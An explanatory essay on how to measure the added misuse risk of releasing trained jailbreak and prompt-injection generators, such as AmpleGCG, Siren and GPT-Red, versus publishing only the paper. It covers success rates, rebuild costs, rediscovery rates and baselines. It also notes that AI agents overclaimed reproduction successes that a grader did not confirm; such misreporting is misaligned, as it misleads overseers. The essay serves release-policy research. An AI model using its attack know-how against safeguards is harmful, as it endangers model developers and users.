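# Measuring the added risk of releasing a trained attack model instead of only the paper

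## What researchers release when they publish an attack

Security researchers attack software and AI systems to find faults, then publish the results so that others can check the work and make repairs. Until recently, a person or a program following fixed rules wrote each attack. Some researchers now train a model, called an attack generator, to produce attacks, such as hostile prompts or exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), against a chosen target. The model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, hold what it has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its maker. The maker therefore has to decide what to release with the paper, and the weights are the hardest part to decide on because they are the finished tool.

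Liao and Sun (2024) state their release decision in *AmpleGCG*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model, also called AmpleGCG, to write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. An older program, GCG, finds such inputs by a slow search. On 100 test requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chatbot whose weights Meta had published, the best version of that search took six hours and reached an attack success rate (the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its stated goal) of 94%. AmpleGCG took six minutes and reached 99%, with a request counted as a success if any of 200 generated inputs worked. It did as well against a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but never exceeded 12% against GPT-4.

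The generator's speed worried Liao and Sun. In their reproducibility statement, they planned to keep the trained generator offline but publish the code for the improved search, which they thought safe because GCG's code was already public. They would release the generated attacks, "or potentially the learned AmpleGCG model itself", to verified organisations that asked. Yet the paper's introduction links to the models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models.

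Both statements are true in a sense. In its notes on the code-sharing site GitHub, the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team behind the work, wrote that it had decided not to release the generator publicly, then told readers where to apply for it. It offered gated access, which is granted only to applicants the owner approves. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a user must share a username and email address with the model's owner before downloading the files, and the owner can ask for more information. Applicants for AmpleGCG also gave a name, an affiliation and a date of birth, and chose a purpose from a menu whose only entry was "Research". Hugging Face grants such requests only to individual users, so gated access did not fit the plan to deal with verified organisations. The form only records what applicants enter, so their identities go unchecked unless someone verifies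 them.

By October 2024 the group had a stronger version, which raised the highest success rate against GPT-4, at 200 tries per request, from 6% to 22%. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) considered the risk of releasing it low, partly because the GCG code and the AmpleGCG models "have already been publicly released". The earlier release, however, had made only the weaker generator available. The first project's notes had not counted the web form as releasing the model, but the second paper did. The second paper is also inconsistent about the new model. Its abstract announces a public release, while an appendix describes a "controlled release" in which users state their research affiliation and intended use.

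The group probably meant the same gated access throughout and used the word "public" loosely. But measuring what the second release added requires knowing who already had the first model, and readers can't tell that from either "withheld" or "public".

### Five things a researcher can hand over

A paper-only release gives the method and results without runnable code or weights. Researchers can also release sample attacks, code or weights, or they can offer hosted access, in which they keep the model on their own machines and let others send it requests.

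| What goes out | What a recipient can do at once | What the recipient still lacks | Can the owner take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Understand the method | Working code, training data, a trained model | No |
| Sample attacks | Try those attacks on a target | Attacks for other goals or other targets | No, but the target's developer can repair the faults they use |
| Code | Run the method, once it is set up | Computing power and, if the method involves training, the training run | The owner can delete the original; copies survive |
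| Weights | Produce new attacks in any quantity | Hardware able to run the model | The owner can stop new downloads but cannot reach existing copies |
| Hosted access | Request attacks within the owner's limits | Control over the model, and privacy from its owner | Yes, at any time, except for attacks already delivered |

Gating restricts who receives something, and an owner can apply it to anything listed in the table. It slows the spread and gives the owner a list of recipients. Gated weights still offer less control than hosted access, because an approved applicant who has downloaded the files can use them or pass them on without the owner knowing. A licence has the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues released their models and data under OPEN RAIL licences, which attach conditions of responsible use to an otherwise open release, but in practice these conditions restrain only people who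 intend to follow them.

The rows also overlap. A few sample attacks illustrate the method, and Liao and Sun point out that a developer can easily fix a small number of successful inputs, but a few million can serve as a training set. The data that Kumar and colleagues prepared for release with AmpleGCG-Plus included about five million pairs of a harmful request and an input that had worked, for the Llama-2 version alone, and their paper lists the training settings. Someone who was refused the weights but given the data could train a similar model in one run.

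Code is the row that varies most. If a method trains a model, someone who receives only the code still has to do the training, but if a method trains nothing, the code is the whole generator. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) describes a program that searches for jailbreaks using an existing seven-billion-parameter model. Anyone can download that model's weights, and the compressed form the program uses fits on one consumer graphics card. The paper reports success on every test request against all 36 chatbots tried. The same automated judge guided the search and scored the result, and the search stopped once the judge recorded a success, so the 100% means that the program eventually produced an attempt the judge accepted. The method creates no new weights to withhold. The nearest equivalent is the material the program accumulates as it runs, which includes a library of strategies and a store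 of earlier successes that supplies up to a third of its opening attempts. More than half of the logged searches succeeded on the opening attempts, before any further search began. The paper does not separate the contribution of the stored material from that of the search, so it is unknown how much weaker the code would be without that material.

### What authors hold back

Authors who see a danger in their own work disagree about which part of it to withhold. *Siren* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) trains small language models to jailbreak a chatbot over several turns of conversation. The training produces a set of adapters, which are compact add-on weights that change how an existing model behaves. Some adapters are public, but people must request the more sensitive ones, or the complete set, by email. The code is on GitHub, and only a limited portion of the recorded attack conversations is public.

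Zhao and Zhang ran Siren with and without the training, which gives a rough measure of what the adapters add. On 50 requests, the untrained seven-billion-parameter model succeeded 12% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude 3.5. The trained model succeeded 70% and 28% of the time. The sample is small (2% is a single request), but the gap for GPT-4o is far too wide to be noise. With the right adapter, a reader starts from the higher figures instead of having to use the method to train the base model up from the lower ones.

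In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) released their attack program but withheld the full database of successful attacks. The program evolves whole fake conversations that lead a chatbot towards a harmful answer. They shared the database only with the companies whose models it affects. Their worry is understandable, because attacks found against one model can work unchanged on others. When they replayed the 40 most harmful attacks found against one openly available model on commercial models, 28 worked on GPT-5 and 7 on Claude Opus 4.7. The public repository contains the search program, its configuration files, the instructions it gives to its helper models, and step-by-step directions for running them.

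ContextualJailbreak published its generator and restricted the output, which looks like the opposite of AmpleGCG's policy of publishing the search code and restricting the generator. The difference makes some sense. AmpleGCG's code was a modest change to a program that anyone could already download, while its weights saved a user hours of computing. ContextualJailbreak has no trained weights, and its helper models can be openly available ones that run locally. Withholding its code would have meant releasing nothing usable, and other researchers would have had to rebuild the program to check the results. Withholding the database probably offers less protection than it appears to. It keeps ready-made attacks from people who cannot or will not run the program, and it gives the affected companies time to respond to those particular attacks, but anyone willing to pay for the computing can generate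 new ones that the companies have never seen. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues concede that some risk remains, but judge that the likely benefit to defenders outweighs it.

### How common each choice is

Individual statements don't show what is usual. The best count so far comes from *Recognition Without Mitigation*, in which Happe and Cito (2026) audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 on AI agents that break into computer systems. A paper qualified if its main contribution was a system in which a language model chooses and carries out offensive actions, and if it reported results from running that system. A June 2026 search of the Scopus literature database returned 215 candidates, of which 35 qualified. To catch work that had appeared only as preprints, Happe and Cito then screened 186 papers that cite two early studies in the field, and added 19.

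One author scored each paper on eleven points drawn from the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences and from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research. The two authors discussed hard cases. Two language models then scored the papers independently, and both authors reviewed every disagreement.

At least 21 of the 54 prototypes (39%) had public source code. Another six papers printed the offensive prompts without the full code. Four state that the code was withheld or access to it was restricted for security reasons. The remaining 23 don't mention availability, so 21 is a minimum.

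Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 70% acknowledged that others could misuse the work, compared with 44% of the rest, so ignorance of the danger does not explain the open releases. But Happe and Cito found that only four of the 54 papers explicitly weighed harms against benefits and stated a decision to go ahead.

These figures have two limits when applied to attack generators. The audit left out programs that only generate exploits or other attack code, which are more similar to a model like AmpleGCG, so the 39% describes a related field. Happe and Cito also scored what authors wrote in their papers, which can differ greatly from what a stranger could obtain. AmpleGCG's reproducibility statement reads as a refusal, but its introduction links to the models.

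### What conferences require

Conferences have some power over what researchers release, since they can reject a paper. Under the 2026 rules that Happe and Cito compared, authors submitting to USENIX Security, one of the main security conferences, must list either the measures they took against harm or the risks that remain. The nearest equivalent in machine learning is the checklist at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences. Authors must append it to their papers, as *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) notes, and they answer most of its questions with yes, no or not applicable.

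Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *REDPHYS*, reprint the questions with their official guidelines. Question 11 covers safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse". Under the guidelines, authors should release such models with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as mandatory usage agreements, restricted access or built-in safety filters. The guidelines qualify this by stating that effective safeguards are hard to provide, that many papers do not need them, and that authors should make a good-faith effort. Question 10, on the wider effects of the work, lists gated release among the possible remedies for harm.

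Under Question 4, however, authors who contribute a new model should give other researchers either some access to it or a way to reproduce it, though they may limit access to registered users. A team that withholds an attack generator's weights entirely must therefore publish a fuller recipe, which makes the weights easier to rebuild. Gated access satisfies both questions, which may be part of its appeal.

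Authors decide whether question 11 applies to their work. Lou and colleagues, who built a public platform that runs twelve attack methods against models used in driving and robotics, answered "not applicable". They explained that the methods were already public and that they were releasing no new attack capabilities or pre-trained models. That is reasonable for a collection of known methods. An author releasing a newly trained generator could hardly answer the same way, but could answer "yes" by describing a sign-up form. Question 11 does not require authors to estimate what the release would add to the tools attackers already have.

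## Defining the uplift to be measured

To estimate what the weights add, an author has to compare two forecasts for a fixed period, say a year. One is the harm attackers would do if both the paper and the weights were public, and the other is the harm they would do with the paper alone. The difference is the marginal uplift of the weights:

$$U = E[H \mid \text{paper and weights}] - E[H \mid \text{paper alone}]$$

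$H$ is the harm done during the period, and $E$ is its expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

$U$ excludes the uplift from publishing the paper instead of nothing. If the idea was the hard part and the training is easy, publishing the paper may do more damage than adding the weights, but that damage is relevant to whether to publish at all, not to whether to add the weights. $U$ also excludes attacks that would have happened anyway, so it can be far smaller than the total harm people do with the tool. For example, someone who uses AmpleGCG to find a jailbreak that the older search would have found the same day adds to that total, but adds to $U$ only through the hours saved.

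Strictly, the first forecast should include whatever defenders do with the weights. But it is easier to estimate the attackers' gain with defences held constant, then subtract the defensive gain (how much the release lets defenders reduce successful attacks).

### The parts of the estimate

Nobody can guess $U$ directly with much confidence, but some of its parts are measurable. For each type of attacker $i$:

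$$U = \sum_i n_i \, m_i \, h_i \left( a_i^{W} p_i^{W} - a_i^{P} p_i^{P} \right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of attackers of that type who would use the tool, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes per month, $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, and $h$ is the harm per success. The superscript $W$ marks values with the weights released, and $P$ marks values with the paper alone. The head start, $m$, is the number of months before these attackers would have had an equally good tool anyway, because someone rebuilt it from the paper or discovered the method independently. The value of $m$ cannot exceed the length of the period.

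If the weights don't change the number of attempts, the bracket is the number of attempts multiplied by the gain in success rate. But the weights often do change it. AmpleGCG succeeded only slightly more often than the older search against Llama-2, but it was so much faster that a user with the same hardware could make sixty times as many attempts. Comparing only success rates would miss most of this advantage, though the extra attempts matter only to attackers who have a use for them.

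The harm per success is usually the least certain part. A test counts a jailbreak as a success when the chatbot answers, but most such answers probably lead to no harm. The number of users is also hard to establish, even after the fact. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers struggle to track who uses openly released models and for what.

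The sum runs over types of attacker because an average would mislead. In an invented example, 200 novices each make ten attempts a month, and the weights raise their success rate from 1% to 6% for ten months, which gives 1,000 extra successes. Five skilled groups each make forty attempts a month, and the weights raise their success rate from 30% to 33%. They would have rebuilt the tool within a month, so they get only six extra successes. But if a novice's success costs the victim $500 and a skilled group's costs $50,000, the novices add $500,000 of harm and the skilled groups add $300,000. An author therefore can't leave the skilled groups out of the estimate just because the tool barely helps them.

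### Who can use what is published

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a framework for judging whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. The framework predates trained jailbreak generators, but its questions match the parts above fairly well.

They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it themselves or from other attackers. The answer determines how much of a head start publication gives them. They warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A state may well employ people who could do the research unaided, but many other attackers have less talent and computing power.

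The next factor is whether attackers can understand and apply what they get. Some never read research, and others read it but lack the money or skills to turn a description into a working attack. At the extreme, a publication contains everything needed for the attack, and trained weights with instructions come close to that.

Together these give what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of attackers who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Each part of a release has its own zone. A strong scientific insight helps highly capable groups that could not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps weaker groups, since strong ones could write it from the paper. Weights help those who cannot pay for the training, and they help more when the training takes more computing. Training a small attack generator may cost little. In that case, the weights mainly spare attackers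 the skill and effort of training, and the people who gain most are those who can run a downloaded model but have never trained one.

For defenders, the framework covers whether they already knew about the problem, how many people would work on a fix, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. A large technology company often has the best chance of making the discovery independently, so it may learn little from publication.

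### Why the lessons of software security may not carry over

Many researchers who favour open release borrow their reasons from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually publish it after giving the developer time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe think this practice is reasonable for software because the developer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Flaws are also plentiful and fairly easy to find, so attackers might well have found the same one anyway.

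Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that much AI misuse works this way, because it often exploits social habits instead of code. In one of their examples, criminals used generated speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Detecting machine-made content helps less than it might, since attackers can train their models to evade the detector. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave aside the other benefits of open science.

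Attack generators fall between the two. Their targets are software and AI models, which somebody can usually change, so the argument about social habits applies less here than it does to voice cloning. But a patch closes only one flaw, and the generator keeps producing attacks on others. Fixes are also easier to distribute for some targets than for others. OpenAI can alter a chatbot it hosts and protect every user at once, whereas Meta cannot update the copies of Llama-2 that people have already downloaded.

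### When similar tools already exist

The usual argument for releasing weights is that attackers already have something similar. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states that a model that only replicates cheap, accessible capabilities adds minimal risk. For such a model, the gain in success and the head start in the formula are both close to zero. Kumar and colleagues relied partly on this reasoning when they released AmpleGCG-Plus.

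AI companies have also adopted versions of this added-risk measure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks judged risk partly against competitors' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies at the time allowed them to relax safeguards if a rival released a comparably dangerous model without equivalent safeguards.

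Williams and colleagues identify three conditions under which such a step would leave the risk of misuse unchanged: attackers know about the existing tool, they can easily switch to it, and the two tools are no more useful together than either is alone. The researchers consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They were writing about safeguards on general-purpose models, but the same conditions apply to a new attack generator. A better-known or easier tool could reach attackers who had never heard of its predecessor.

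A second tool can find things the first misses, even if its overall score makes it look redundant. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten inexpensive language models on 95 software flaws that an AI system built by their company, AISLE, had already found. Four passes with the best single model found 65 of the flaws, while one pass with each of four leading models found 68 on average. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70, at about half the cost of the best model's four passes. The models missed partly different flaws. Attack generators may well differ in the same way, and an author can check by counting the targets or requests on which only the new generator succeeds.

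Authors who point to existing tools rarely measure them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with what is already available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* found the same weakness in earlier studies of misuse and proposed a framework for such comparisons in 2024. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI compared their biological and cyber capabilities with those of open models that an attacker could use instead, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

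NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed in its 2024 report on open weights that most evidence concerns models already released, so it is of little use for assessing the next one in advance. This is a serious problem for a regulator but a much smaller one for researchers who have a finished attack generator, because they can run it alongside the public alternatives before deciding whether to release it.

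The result should be stated in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, an attack model that is "twice as effective as existing tools" could add two successful attacks a year or two million.

### Baselines that move

Even an accurate comparison with the latest tools can mislead when a whole field relies on it repeatedly. Suppose attackers carry out 100 successful attacks a year, each new tool raises that number by 15%, and everyone accepts any release that adds less than 20% to what was possible before.

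| Release | Successful attacks per year | Rise over the previous level | Rise over the starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – | – |
| First | 115 | 15% | 15% |
| Second | 132 | 15% | 32% |
| Third | 152 | 15% | 52% |
| Fourth | 175 | 15% | 75% |
| Fifth | 201 | 15% | 101% |

All five releases pass, and successful attacks double. A limit of 50% above the starting level would have stopped the third release. These numbers are invented, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial rise in overall risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that AI developers use different baselines, which makes a gradual rise across the industry harder to notice. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* therefore asks developers to state whether they are comparing a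 model with the world before modern AI or with the most dangerous models already available.

A moving baseline is also easy to game. The LessWrong essay *marginal risk is bs* points out that a developer can shrink each marginal increase by taking smaller steps. A team facing a 10% limit could split a 15% improvement into two releases of about 7% each. Having more developers makes the problem worse, because if ten of them each add 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month.

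A reader of the essay answered with an extreme case to show how little the last developer can add. In it, several companies are each 80% likely to build an AI system capable of killing everyone, and there is a 10% chance that whichever system comes first is safe. With one company, the chance of disaster is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4% and a third to 89.3%. The third company can truthfully say it added less than three percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that was already likely. The order in which the companies are counted determines which one looks nearly harmless.

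A fixed baseline avoids this, but it has its own drawback. Suppose a sixth team builds a tool that does exactly what the fifth team's does, works on the same targets and is no easier to use. Measured from the starting level, it appears to double the number of attacks. But if the team withholds it, attackers will download the fifth tool instead, and only the researchers who wanted to check the work will lose anything. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), written on behalf of the Frontier Model Forum's member AI companies, makes the related point that a static standard could handicap careful developers if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

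This reply is right about true duplicates. Withholding one achieves almost nothing, and an honest estimate of $U$ should be near zero. The reply fails when authors use "close substitute" for a tool that is 15% better than the earlier one, or for one that anybody can download when the earlier one required an application. Reporting both the marginal figure and the rise since a fixed date resolves most of the difficulty, because the first measures the effect of this decision and the second shows the combined effect of a series of such decisions.

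Some substitutes do not exist yet, but researchers often argue that another group will soon publish one. Shevlane and Dafoe want authors to disregard this argument and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a similar danger among companies, each of which might behave recklessly because it expects the others to. But the other group need not follow a rule meant for the whole field, and if it will publish in March, withholding the tool in January delays its availability by two months. An estimate of $U$ should therefore use the other group's likely publication date to calculate the head start. An author who accepts Shevlane and Dafoe's view can calculate the head start a second time, counting only what attackers would discover or rebuild themselves, and base the decision on that figure.

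### Estimating the counterfactual from rediscovered flaws

The head start depends on something that did not happen, so nobody can observe it directly. In computer security, a useful proxy is a flaw that two people report independently. The second report is evidence of what would have happened if the first person had kept quiet.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the records of two web browsers, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if different parties had reported it, and found that 12.7% had been. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798), 21.9% for Android (77 of 352) and 3.5% for OpenSSL (2 of 57).

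The result depends on the counting method. An earlier version reported rates about three percentage points higher for both browsers, partly because it included duplicates generated by Google's own testing software. Other studies that Herr and colleagues cite found less rediscovery. One of them, a RAND Corporation study of a small private collection of flaws, found a rate of 5.76% within a year and below 1% within 90 days.

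These records can understate or overstate how often attackers rediscover flaws. They leave out criminals and intelligence agencies, who do not report what they find. They also stop when a fix becomes public, because after that nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. On the other hand, they count researchers who privately report a known flaw to the software's maker, which does not help attackers. Selecting severe flaws probably raises the rate, since *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, found that people rediscover severe flaws more often than others.

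A rediscovery rate has to come with a period before it can say anything about the head start. If the chance of rediscovery is constant from month to month, a rate of 5.76% a year leaves an average head start of 11.7 months out of twelve. A rate of one third a year still leaves 9.9 months. One third every three months leaves only 5.9. So "someone else might have found it" is a weak defence of a release unless the someone else is likely to be quick. (The constant rate is a simplification. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.)

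Language models have probably raised these rates, since people who ask similar models similar questions tend to get similar answers. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, told a security mailing list in April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo, the period when those who know about a flaw keep it secret while others prepare a fix. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security flaws in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, are now reported more than once. This is one developer's impression, but the figure is well above any in the older data.

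Two controlled tests gave roughly consistent results, although one covered only six flaws, too few to establish much. The best model in HoF-Bench rediscovered 68% of the flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models three tries each at six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and got six hits in 54 attempts. Much of the gap between these rates comes from how the studies count. HoF-Bench counts a flaw as found if any of four passes finds it, and by a similar count David and Gervais's best model found two of the six. All six were also in systems software written in C, where the median model in HoF-Bench found only 31% of flaws.

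Neither test measures the natural rate of rediscovery. The models in both were told which files to examine, which removes much of the search, and neither test shows how many people would have looked. Simecek and colleagues also work for a company that sells flaw-finding software.

To apply the method to attack generators, a researcher could list earlier generators and record how many months passed before an independent team without the weights matched each one's success rate against the same target. The list would have to include generators that nobody matched, because leaving them out would make the head start look too short. These times would probably be shorter than those for software flaws, since a second team needs only an equally effective tool, not an identical one.

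## Estimating how hard it is to rebuild the tool from the paper

Past rebuilds give a base rate, but an author with a finished generator can also have someone try to rebuild it from the paper before deciding whether to release it. This test measures the reproduction gap, which is the time, money and skill a reader of the paper needs to build a working tool, and the performance lost in the rebuild. The estimate of $U$ depends on all four. The time largely determines the head start, $m$. The lost performance determines $p^P$, the success rate of attackers who have only the paper. The money and skill determine which attackers can rebuild the tool at all.

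Anyone who rebuilds the tool may post it online, which could end the head start for everyone. The author therefore has to consider how hard rebuilding it would be for the most capable person likely to share it, even if most attackers could never do it.

### Pricing what the paper leaves out

The first step is to list everything a reader would need to rebuild the tool but would not get. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri et al., 2026) describes a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it. For an attack generator, the missing items are mostly training data, training settings, code, computing power and practical know-how. For example, to rebuild AmpleGCG from the search code that Liao and Sun planned to publish, a reader would have had to run the search on many requests, keep the inputs that worked and train a model on them.

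Most of these items have a market price. Replacing missing data costs whatever it takes to generate it again, replacing missing code costs an engineer's time or an AI agent's fee, and computing power costs the rent on the hardware. Missing settings add the cost of extra training runs, since the reader has to find good values by trial and error. Papers are often vague even about the basics. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) needed the computing requirements of 100 machine-learning papers but could take the figure directly from the paper for only 20 of them.

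Know-how can't be priced directly, so the second step is to measure how much performance is lost when someone else follows the paper's instructions. An independent team or an AI agent gets exactly what the public would get and tries to build the tool. Members of the author's own group are a poor choice because they know things the paper omits. They may also want the rebuild to succeed, since that would make releasing the weights look harmless.

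RECLAIM offers a usable protocol. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues fixed in advance the result to reproduce, the criteria for success and a compute limit. A separate language model then graded each attempt from its logs and outputs. The agents claimed 128 successes, but the grader confirmed 73 in total, so the agents' own reports would have been a bad guide. Salunkhe and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per paper, but an author should allow several, because a real attacker can try again.

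The last step is to run the rebuilt and original tools against the same targets, with the same number of tries and the same judge. The rebuild also needs its full training budget, or the gap between the two tools will look too wide. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email), retrained two published attack generators, first on a limited budget and then on their full published schedules. With the full schedules, both did better against nearly every defence, and one improved substantially.

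### From the text to working code

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on rebuilding code. In it, AI agents rebuilt 30 published jailbreak attacks, taking 28.2 minutes on average and 96 at most. The agents could consult the original code for 22 of the attacks and had only the text for the other eight. In a sample of 12 attacks, a rebuild used about 3.9 million tokens, the word fragments that AI companies bill for. About 3.2 million of these were cached repeats, which companies usually sell at a discount. If new tokens cost $5 per million and cached ones a tenth of that, one rebuild costs about $5.

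The eight attacks rebuilt from text alone fell short of their published success rates by 4.5 percentage points on average, while the 22 rebuilt with code exceeded theirs by an average of 2.0 points. These differences nearly cancel out, so the average across all 30 rebuilt attacks is only 0.26 points above the published rates.

Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks, both from the paper alone and with the original code. Mean success was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The code added about 5 percentage points for two attacks, 10 for a third, 35 for a fourth and 49 for the fifth. It helped most with complicated methods, mainly by specifying small details that the text left open.

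The average of about 20 points probably overstates what code usually adds. Fang and colleagues chose the five partly because those rebuilds had gained most over the published results, and two of them are versions of the same method. The agents also ran on models from late 2025, and newer models may lose less without the code. The choice of agent can matter a lot. When the researchers replaced one of their models with a weaker one, success on a complicated attack fell from 100% to 46%.

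These results don't measure how hard it is to get from code to trained weights. The rebuilt attacks are fairly short programs, all under 1,400 lines, that use existing models. An agent that has rebuilt the training code for an attack generator still has to collect the data, rent the hardware and get the training to work. But there is already little difference between having the paper and having the code, and Fang and colleagues have reduced it further by publishing their system. They acknowledge that easier reproduction may make misuse easier.

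### From code to trained weights

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate the cost of rebuilding a small attack generator. The NVIDIA team started with Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. They used 16 H100s, a type of data-centre chip, half for training and half for judging the generated attacks. One pass through the training data took about 15 hours, and three passes gave the best results on the goals used in training. Three passes therefore take about 720 chip-hours, or $1,440 at the $2 per H100-hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume. A newcomer who needs five runs to get one good model would pay $7,200, plus the smaller cost of having a larger model write about 36,000 training prompts.

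In the same experiment, training raised the success rate of Qwen3-8B's attacks from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal used in training. On new kinds of goal, the rate rose only from 21% to 29%, although another version of the generator reached 38%. The untrained model is therefore already a weak attack tool, and reporting only the first pair of figures would exaggerate how much the trained weights add for an attacker with a new kind of goal.

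Other projects have needed less. *Active Attacks* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter attacker, mostly on a single graphics processor. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports that training a seven- or eight-billion-parameter model to attack and defend at once took roughly two to three and a half hours per run. Even designing a new attack without a paper to follow can be affordable. *AgenticRed* (2026) puts the computing cost of one five-day automated search for new attack systems at $500 to $1,000.

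Hardware is therefore a minor obstacle to rebuilding a small generator, but getting the training right may be a bigger one. *PISmith* (2026) describes a four-billion-parameter generator for prompt injection, trained on 100 examples, that succeeded on 87% of single attempts against a model hardened against such attacks. A standard training method reached 5% with the same starting model and data. The new method makes two changes to the standard one. Leaving out one change cut the success rate to 57%, and leaving out the other cut it to 9%. A rebuilder who misunderstood one detail could spend the full training budget and end up with a tool that hardly works.

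The paper describes both changes, so a careful reader gets the most valuable part of the work without the weights. This is a reason to consider the decisions to release the weights and to publish the method together. If a generator owes most of its performance to a trick that takes a page to explain, withholding the weights but publishing the trick mainly stops people who cannot train a model. Leaving out the trick would make the tool much harder to rebuild, but it would also prevent other researchers from checking the result.

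Rebuilding an attacker trained at the scale of a leading AI company looks far more expensive. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, with roughly as much computing power as it used in the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI also started from GPT-5.5, whose weights it hasn't released, so an outsider would have to start from a different model as well as pay for the training. Releasing the weights of a generator like this could give nearly every attacker a head start that lasts the whole year. For a generator like NVIDIA's, a competent machine-learning engineer could probably close most of the gap in a few weeks.

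### Prompting a general model instead

Attackers can instruct a capable general model to write attacks instead of rebuilding the generator. If that works as well as the trained generator, releasing the weights adds little risk, however expensive the generator was to train.

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They first removed the attacking models' safety training, since these models would otherwise often have refused, and then had them use four known methods of jailbreaking by conversation. An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers conclude that each stronger open model increases the risk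 to AI systems already in use. Each stronger open model also shrinks the marginal uplift of older attack generators, even if nobody rebuilds them.

Their strongest attackers are now well out of date. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar comparison with newer models in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026). Teams of agents, all running on the same general-purpose model, searched for prompt injections in 100 scenarios. A target resisted in a scenario if the first 150 attempts failed. On average, seven target models resisted in 42.1% of scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash, and in 23.1% when it was the much stronger Gemini 4 Argon. The change was most visible for the strongest target, Gemini 4 Argon. It had resisted every attack from the three weaker Gemini models, but when it was also the attacker, it broke through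 in 13 of the 100 scenarios, and in 34 when the limit rose to 320 attempts.

Three of the models that anyone can download broke Gemini 3.6 Flash, an older target, in 85% to 91% of scenarios, about as often as Google's own Gemini 3.8 Flash did, but none broke Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest target, in more than 4%. These rates do not directly measure harm, because the attacks only had to trigger a harmless, unrelated action. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the safety filters around the Gemini models, both attackers and targets. An outsider who rents a Gemini model would have to get past those filters.

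The experiment also gives a rare measurement of how much strategies saved from earlier runs help an attacker. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, a library of these strategies helped the weaker of two attackers cut the target's resistance from 91% to 73%. It made almost no difference for the stronger attacker, Gemini 4 Argon (35% without it and 34% with it). When Gemini 4 Argon started with an empty library and added its own successes during the run, resistance fell to 5%. If this holds more widely, withholding a database like ContextualJailbreak's would do little to hinder an attacker with a strong general model.

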